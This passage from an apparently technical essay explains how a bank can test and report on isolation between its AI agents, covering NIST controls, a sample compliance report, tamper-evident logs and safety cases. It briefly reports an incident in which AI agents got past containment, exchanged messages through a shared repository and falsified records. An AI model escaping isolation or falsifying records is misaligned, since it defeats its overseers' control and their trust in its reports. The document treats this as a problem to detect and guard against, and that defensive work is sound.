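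The value of 0.8 for *d* is a guess, but the bank can measure *d* by planting faults, as it did with its penetration testers. Ten faults a year would give only a rough figure. Even if the nightly scripts found all ten, the 95% upper limit on the share of such breaks they miss would be about 26%.

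## What a compliance report on agent isolation should show

A year of the bank's nightly tests produces more than 50,000 results, and almost nobody outside the security team will look at them. The people who make decisions read a report instead. An auditor judges whether the bank's statements about isolation are true. A supervisor decides whether to order repairs, a corporate customer decides whether to trust the intake agent with its accounts, and the board decides whether to accept the remaining risk or pay to reduce it.

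The result "penetration test passed" helps none of them, because it could describe 15 days of attacks from inside research's container or two days of guessing passwords from outside. It also leaves out which agents the testers never started from and what has changed since the test. *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations* (2021), the revised guide for assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes a similar point. It says that assessments "are not about checklists, simple pass/fail results", or paperwork for getting through audits.

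### Three claims

"The control works" can mean three things, and each needs its own evidence:

- The control is well designed. If it does what its specification requires, it will block what the bank wants to block.
- The control was in place on a certain date.
- The control worked throughout a period. Auditors call this operating effectiveness.

Suppose reporting's proxy rule was lost in a server move on March 10 and the bank restored it on March 11. A reviewer who read the rule in January could correctly call it well designed, and a tester who ran the egress test on March 31 could correctly record it as in place, but neither would know that it had been missing for a day.

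Auditors often check the third claim on a sample of days. If a control failed on one night out of 92, a random sample of 25 nights has a 27% chance of including that night. If it failed on three nights, the chance of catching at least one is 62%. The bank has a result for every night, so it should give the auditors all 92 results.

A control can also work reliably and still be badly designed, like a proxy that correctly permits a website where anyone can upload files. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that the company's agents got past the intended boundaries "despite existing controls" in the July 2026 incident. A report that only listed those controls would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that agents could get past them.

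### How NIST's guide gathers evidence

NIST (2022) released the final version of the guide, SP 800-53A, in January 2022. NIST gives assessors three methods. Here is how they might apply to the claim that research cannot read credit's tables:

| Method | What the assessor does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Examine | Reads the database roles and the record of changes to them | A role that the server doesn't enforce |
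| Interview | Asks the database team who can change a role | Anything the team doesn't know |
| Test | Runs the forbidden query from research's container and compares the result with the expected refusal | What happened on other days |

Examining a design is the best way to judge it, and an interview can explain why a repair took so long. But only a test shows that the server refuses the query. NIST (2016) also counts automated checks as tests if they compare the desired state with the actual one, so the bank's nightly scripts qualify.

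Each method also has a depth and a coverage, which NIST describes as its intended rigour and scope. One query against each of credit's 40 tables has broad coverage but little depth, while three days of attacks on a single table has depth but little coverage. A reader needs to know both, because "we tested the database" could describe either test.

The controls themselves are in a separate catalogue, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. US federal agencies have to use it, and many companies choose to. Several entries cover parts of agent isolation:

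| Control | Requirement | Gap for the bank's agents |
|---|---|---|
| SC-7, boundary protection | Monitor and control traffic at external boundaries and key internal ones | The bank decides which internal boundaries are key |
| SC-39, process isolation | Give each running process its own execution domain | Agents in separate processes can share a cache |
| SC-4, information in shared system resources | Prevent unintended transfers through shared resources | Hidden channels fall under another entry, SC-31 |
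| CA-8, penetration testing | Test chosen systems at a chosen frequency | The bank makes both choices |
| CA-9, internal system connections | Authorise, document and review internal connections | One authorisation can cover a whole class of components |

*SC-39 Process Isolation* explains that one process must not be able to modify another's running code. This requirement is necessary, but OpenAI's containers could have met it while the agents in them exchanged messages through the package repository.

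CA-9 is the closest thing to a communications matrix. For each connection, the organisation records what kind of information passes and regularly reviews whether it still needs the connection. CA-9 also lets the organisation authorise a whole class of components, which makes sense for printers. If the bank authorised "all AI agents" this way, it would comply with CA-9 while leaving all 20 directions open.

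The catalogue also has baselines, which are starter sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. csf.tools' *SC-39* shows process isolation in all three baselines of the previous revision. For the current revision, myctrl.tools' *SC System and Communications Protection* lists SC-4 only for moderate and high impact. myctrl.tools' *CA-2(2) Specialized Assessments* includes malicious user testing and data leakage assessments as options, but lists the control only for high impact. So a company can truthfully report that it meets the low baseline without having examined its shared services. The bank should name the baseline it used and fill in every blank that NIST leaves to the organisation, such as the frequency in CA-8.

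NIST plans to adapt the catalogue to AI through overlays, which are sets of controls and guidance tailored to a particular use. One proposed overlay covers systems of several agents. As of October 20, 2026, however, the project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, offered only an annotated outline for predictive AI. (NIST had just renamed the project because an executive order tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) So a supplier who claims to follow NIST's multi-agent overlay is citing something that doesn't exist yet.

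### The contents, field by field

- System version. The bank lists the version of each model, prompt, tool, sandbox and rule file, with the date of every change. ZioSec recommends putting timestamps and version identifiers on test results, so that readers can check that the evidence belongs to the system actually in use.
- Communications matrix. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a message from research to credit is normal business or a failure.
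- Tests run. Each entry gives the claim, the assumed attacker, where the script ran and how often.
- Tests not run, with reasons. Singh's note on DreamBench-SWE, which claims isolation for files but not for the network, is a good short model.
- The tester's independence and access. NIST's standard for independent assessors is strict: they have no conflict of interest, don't assess their own work, aren't managers or employees of the organisation and don't act as its advocates. PCI DSS accepts an employee from a separate part of the organisation. Either can be reasonable, but the reader should know which one applied, and whether the tester had the source code.
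- Positive controls. If any failed, the bank lists the negative results that don't count because of it.
- Failures. For each one, the bank gives the time the boundary opened, the time somebody noticed and the time of the repair. Slow detection calls for more frequent tests, while slow repair calls for more staff or clearer ownership.
- Retests, including attempts by other routes.
- Exceptions. These are weaknesses the bank knows about and has decided to live with for now. Each has an owner, a reason and an expiry date, after which it counts as a failure.
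- Remaining risk, and who accepted it. NIST requires a senior official to accept the risk explicitly before a federal system goes into operation.

The exceptions are probably the field that companies most want to leave vague. The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that two employees raised an alarm with top executives months before OpenAI's agents got loose. Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A list of exceptions would have required an executive to sign for the weaknesses and the company to reconsider them when the exceptions expired, though it wouldn't have forced anyone to fix them. NIST also requires a plan of action with milestones for known weaknesses, which makes it harder to renew the same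 exception every quarter.

### A sample page

The sample below covers the bank's third quarter, with a poor version beside it. The bank tests 144 blocked cells every night, 114 between different agents and 30 between copies of the same agent.

| Field | Poor version | Better version |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Agent isolation is effective. Penetration test passed. | Every tested boundary held on 89 of 92 nights. On the other three, reporting could read credit's cached data. |
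| System | Loan platform | Production, July 1 to September 30, 2026. Five agents, 14 changes. Versions in Annex A. |
| Permitted flows | Agents communicate securely. | Six message routes, listed in Annex B. Everything else blocked. |
| Tests run | Over 13,000 tests, 99.98% passed | 144 blocked cells, nightly, by script from each agent's container. Assumed attacker can run any command there but has no administrator rights on the host. |
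| Tests not run | – | No penetration test from payments or reporting. No test of channels through shared hardware. |
| Testers | Qualified professionals | Scripts: security testing team, which doesn't run the agents. Penetration test: outside firm, 20 days in June, with source code. Research got a new model on September 2, after that test. |
| Positive controls | – | All worked except on July 19, when the message queue was down. Team repeated the 19 affected tests that morning. All blocked. |
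| Failures | One minor issue, resolved | Cache update on August 11 at 15:00 opened credit's entries to reporting. Found after 11 hours, repaired 56 hours later. Cache log shows no reads except the test's own. Staff had classed the update as minor and skipped the tests due after a change. |
| Retest | – | August 14: original read, plus marker searches from every agent, with and without logging in. All refused. Credit could still read its entries. |
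| Exceptions | None significant | Reporting can tell from database reply times when research is busy (about 0.07 bits per run). Owner: head of databases. Expires December 31, 2026. |
| Remaining risk | Low | False data in a correctly formatted message still gets through. There may be channels nobody has listed. Accepted by the chief risk officer, October 9. |

Every line of the poor version could be defended as true, but the better version gives the board questions to ask, such as why it took 56 hours to restore one permission or who decides that an update is minor.

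The better version also makes the bank look worse. A customer comparing it with a competitor's report that lists no failures might choose the competitor, whose tests may have missed the same kind of failure. Supervisors and large customers can reduce this problem by asking every supplier for the same fields and by being more suspicious of an empty failure row than of one failure the company found itself.

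### Measures

The poor version's pass rate of 99.98% is correct, with three failures in 13,248 attempts. But the rate doesn't show that credit's cached data was open for 67 hours, during which the bank handled about 560 applications. The bank could have raised the rate to 100% by deleting the cache test.

The number of findings is also an unreliable measure of isolation. If a penetration test produces 12 findings one year and four the next, the system may have improved, or the second team may have had less time or a narrower scope. Average repair times can hide the worst case. If four failed boundaries took 1, 2, 3 and 90 days to repair, the average is 24 days, but the reader most needs to know that one took 90 days.

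These measures would tell the bank's readers more:

| Measure | Bank's result |
|---|---|
| Listed blocked cells tested with a working positive control | 144 of 144 |
| Connections seen in production but missing from the inventory | 1 |
| Longest time any boundary was open | 67 hours |
| Changes followed by the tests they should have triggered | 13 of 14 |
| Planted faults found by the nightly scripts in the past year | 8 of 10 |
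| Exceptions past their expiry date | 0 |

The second row shows whether the list behind the first row is complete. The planted faults are the only direct measure of how good the tests are. But catching 8 out of 10 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, so the bank should print that range next to the result.

### Evidence that nobody can quietly change

Some of OpenAI's agents falsified records in July, so readers will ask who could have edited the test results. AU-9, the control in NIST's catalogue for protecting audit records, includes options for write-once storage, a separate physical system, cryptographic protection and requiring two people to approve changes. The bank could send its results to a log server in a separate cloud account that none of the five agents can reach. The reporting agent normally writes summaries for regulators, but it shouldn't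 write this one because it is one of the agents being tested.

To protect results against the bank's own staff too, each night's record can include a hash that depends on the night before:

$$h_n = H(r_n \,\|\, h_{n-1})$$

Here *r*ₙ is the record for night *n*, *H* is a standard hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. If someone later changes the August 12 record from "fail" to "pass", its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. Someone with full control of the log server could recalculate the whole chain, so the bank also emails the latest hash to its auditor every week. These measures make later edits detectable, but they don't prove that a record was true when the script wrote it. If the records also have consecutive numbers, a missing night will stand out.

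The reader also has to know that the tested system is the one in use. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, notes that outsiders currently can't confirm this for AI models, or that a published transcript is complete. She compares them with operating systems that have reproducible builds, where each component has a hash. The bank can record the hashes of its container images and rule files, and let the auditor compare them with production on a day the auditor picks. The bank can't do this for a model hosted by a supplier, so the report should say that the bank relies on the supplier's version name.

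The results should be machine-readable as well, so that an auditor can recount the passes instead of trusting the summary. NIST publishes its assessment procedures in a format called OSCAL, short for Open Security Controls Assessment Language, and as ordinary spreadsheets. The format matters less than the content. One record of the failed test might look like this:

```
{
  "test": "reporting-to-credit-storage-cache",
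  "time": "2026-08-12T02:00:14",
  "configuration": "sha256:9f2c...",
  "expected": "permission denied",
  "observed": "marker returned",
  "positive_control": "credit read its own entry",
  "result": "fail"
}
```

ZioSec wants financial firms to demand machine-readable test evidence from AI suppliers, instead of or alongside questionnaires. ZioSec would gain business from this, but the idea is still good because a questionnaire answer such as "yes, we isolate our agents" is very weak evidence.

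Ordinary activity logs are not enough to show that agents are isolated. FINOS's *Governance as Code* presents a loan approval demonstration that collects traces and metrics from every step, so that a bank can reconstruct how it reached a decision. These traces show which routes the agents used, but not whether other routes were closed.

The bank should withhold working commands, internal addresses, the current marker strings and the details of any weakness it hasn't repaired, because these would help an attacker. It can share them in confidence with its auditor and supervisor, and tell customers the type of failure, the data involved, how long the failure lasted and the result of the retest. Withholding the existence of a failure is harder to justify. A statement such as "One failure, details withheld until the repair on November 3" gives attackers very little information and lets customers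 know when to ask for the details.

### What existing regimes ask for

| Regime | What outsiders get | Does it reach agent isolation? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, Type 2 | Auditor's report on controls over a period | Only if the company includes isolation controls |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate for how a company manages AI | Not specifically |
| California's SB 53 | Published safety framework; incident reports to the state | Only for the largest model developers, and only where catastrophe is possible |
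| New York's RAISE Act | Similar | Similar |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Probably depends on what the developer's framework promises |

A SOC 2 report, which independent accountants write about a company's controls, comes closest to covering the three claims, and business customers often ask for one. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed and whether they were in place on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions found. But the company describes its own system and selects the controls that meet the general criteria, so a bank's report could cover staff passwords and office firewalls and leave out that five agents share a cache. A customer should check that the system description includes the agents before reading the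 auditor's opinion.

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. Certification auditors check that a company has things like policies, risk assessments, assigned responsibilities and a process for improvement. A certified company is perhaps more likely to test its isolation boundaries, but the certificate doesn't show that any particular boundary worked.

The three state laws apply to the biggest developers of frontier models, so an ordinary bank isn't covered. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting these companies to design and disclose their own risk practices while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed the published frameworks should be. SB 53 is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than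 $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that reads another customer's file falls far below that threshold.

The laws may apply indirectly to how developers isolate their own agents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote partly to comply with SB 53, covers models deployed externally and "in some cases" internal use, where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's agents were in an internal evaluation when they attacked Hugging Face, so whether the framework covers such an evaluation depends on how broadly the company reads "some cases".

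New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it requires developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls Illinois's audit requirement the first of its kind in a state law. Outside audits improve on self-reporting, but auditors need specific claims to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing has got ahead of the evidence, because AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about risk that can be clearly verified or refuted. Isolation should be one of the easier places to start, because a tester can refute a claim such as "No agent in an evaluation can leave data where another can read it"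 in an afternoon.

### Safety cases

The bank's report lists results and leaves the conclusion partly to the reader, whereas a safety case starts from the conclusion and argues for it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

For the bank, the top claim might be that an attacker who controls research can't cause a wrongful payment. That claim splits into four smaller ones: research can't write to payments' queue, payments rejects unsigned approvals, research can't obtain the payment key, and research can't get credit to approve a bad loan. This layout makes it easy to see that the last claim is the weakest, because research is supposed to influence credit. A reader could easily overlook that in a long list of passed tests.

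OpenAI's guidelines in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, propose requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

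According to 卜 (Bu) in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the case has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Containment requires several layers of protection around both the sandbox and the infrastructure it runs on, ongoing attack tests, and transcripts that nobody can alter. If staff don't respond to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

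Under the guidelines, someone from another team also looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report that the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the argument is valid. If anyone finds a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start its procedure for pausing every affected run.

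That last rule is better than a quarterly reporting date because a safety case lists the facts it depends on and lapses when one of them turns out to be false. The bank's third-quarter report stays on file as "89 of 92 nights" regardless of what anyone discovers in October.

The main weakness is that OpenAI writes the case, reviews it and decides whether to proceed. Leaders with a veto may have a release date to meet, and the Straits Times article shows how that conflict went before July. OpenAI has tried to change the incentives by making safety part of the performance reviews of those responsible. The guidelines also require it to publish the findings of investigations into serious incidents, but outsiders would learn much more from the dissent reports.

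The bank could copy the dissent report cheaply. Each quarter, someone from the card department with access to the raw results could spend two days arguing that the isolation report is wrong, and the board could read the argument together with the security team's reply.
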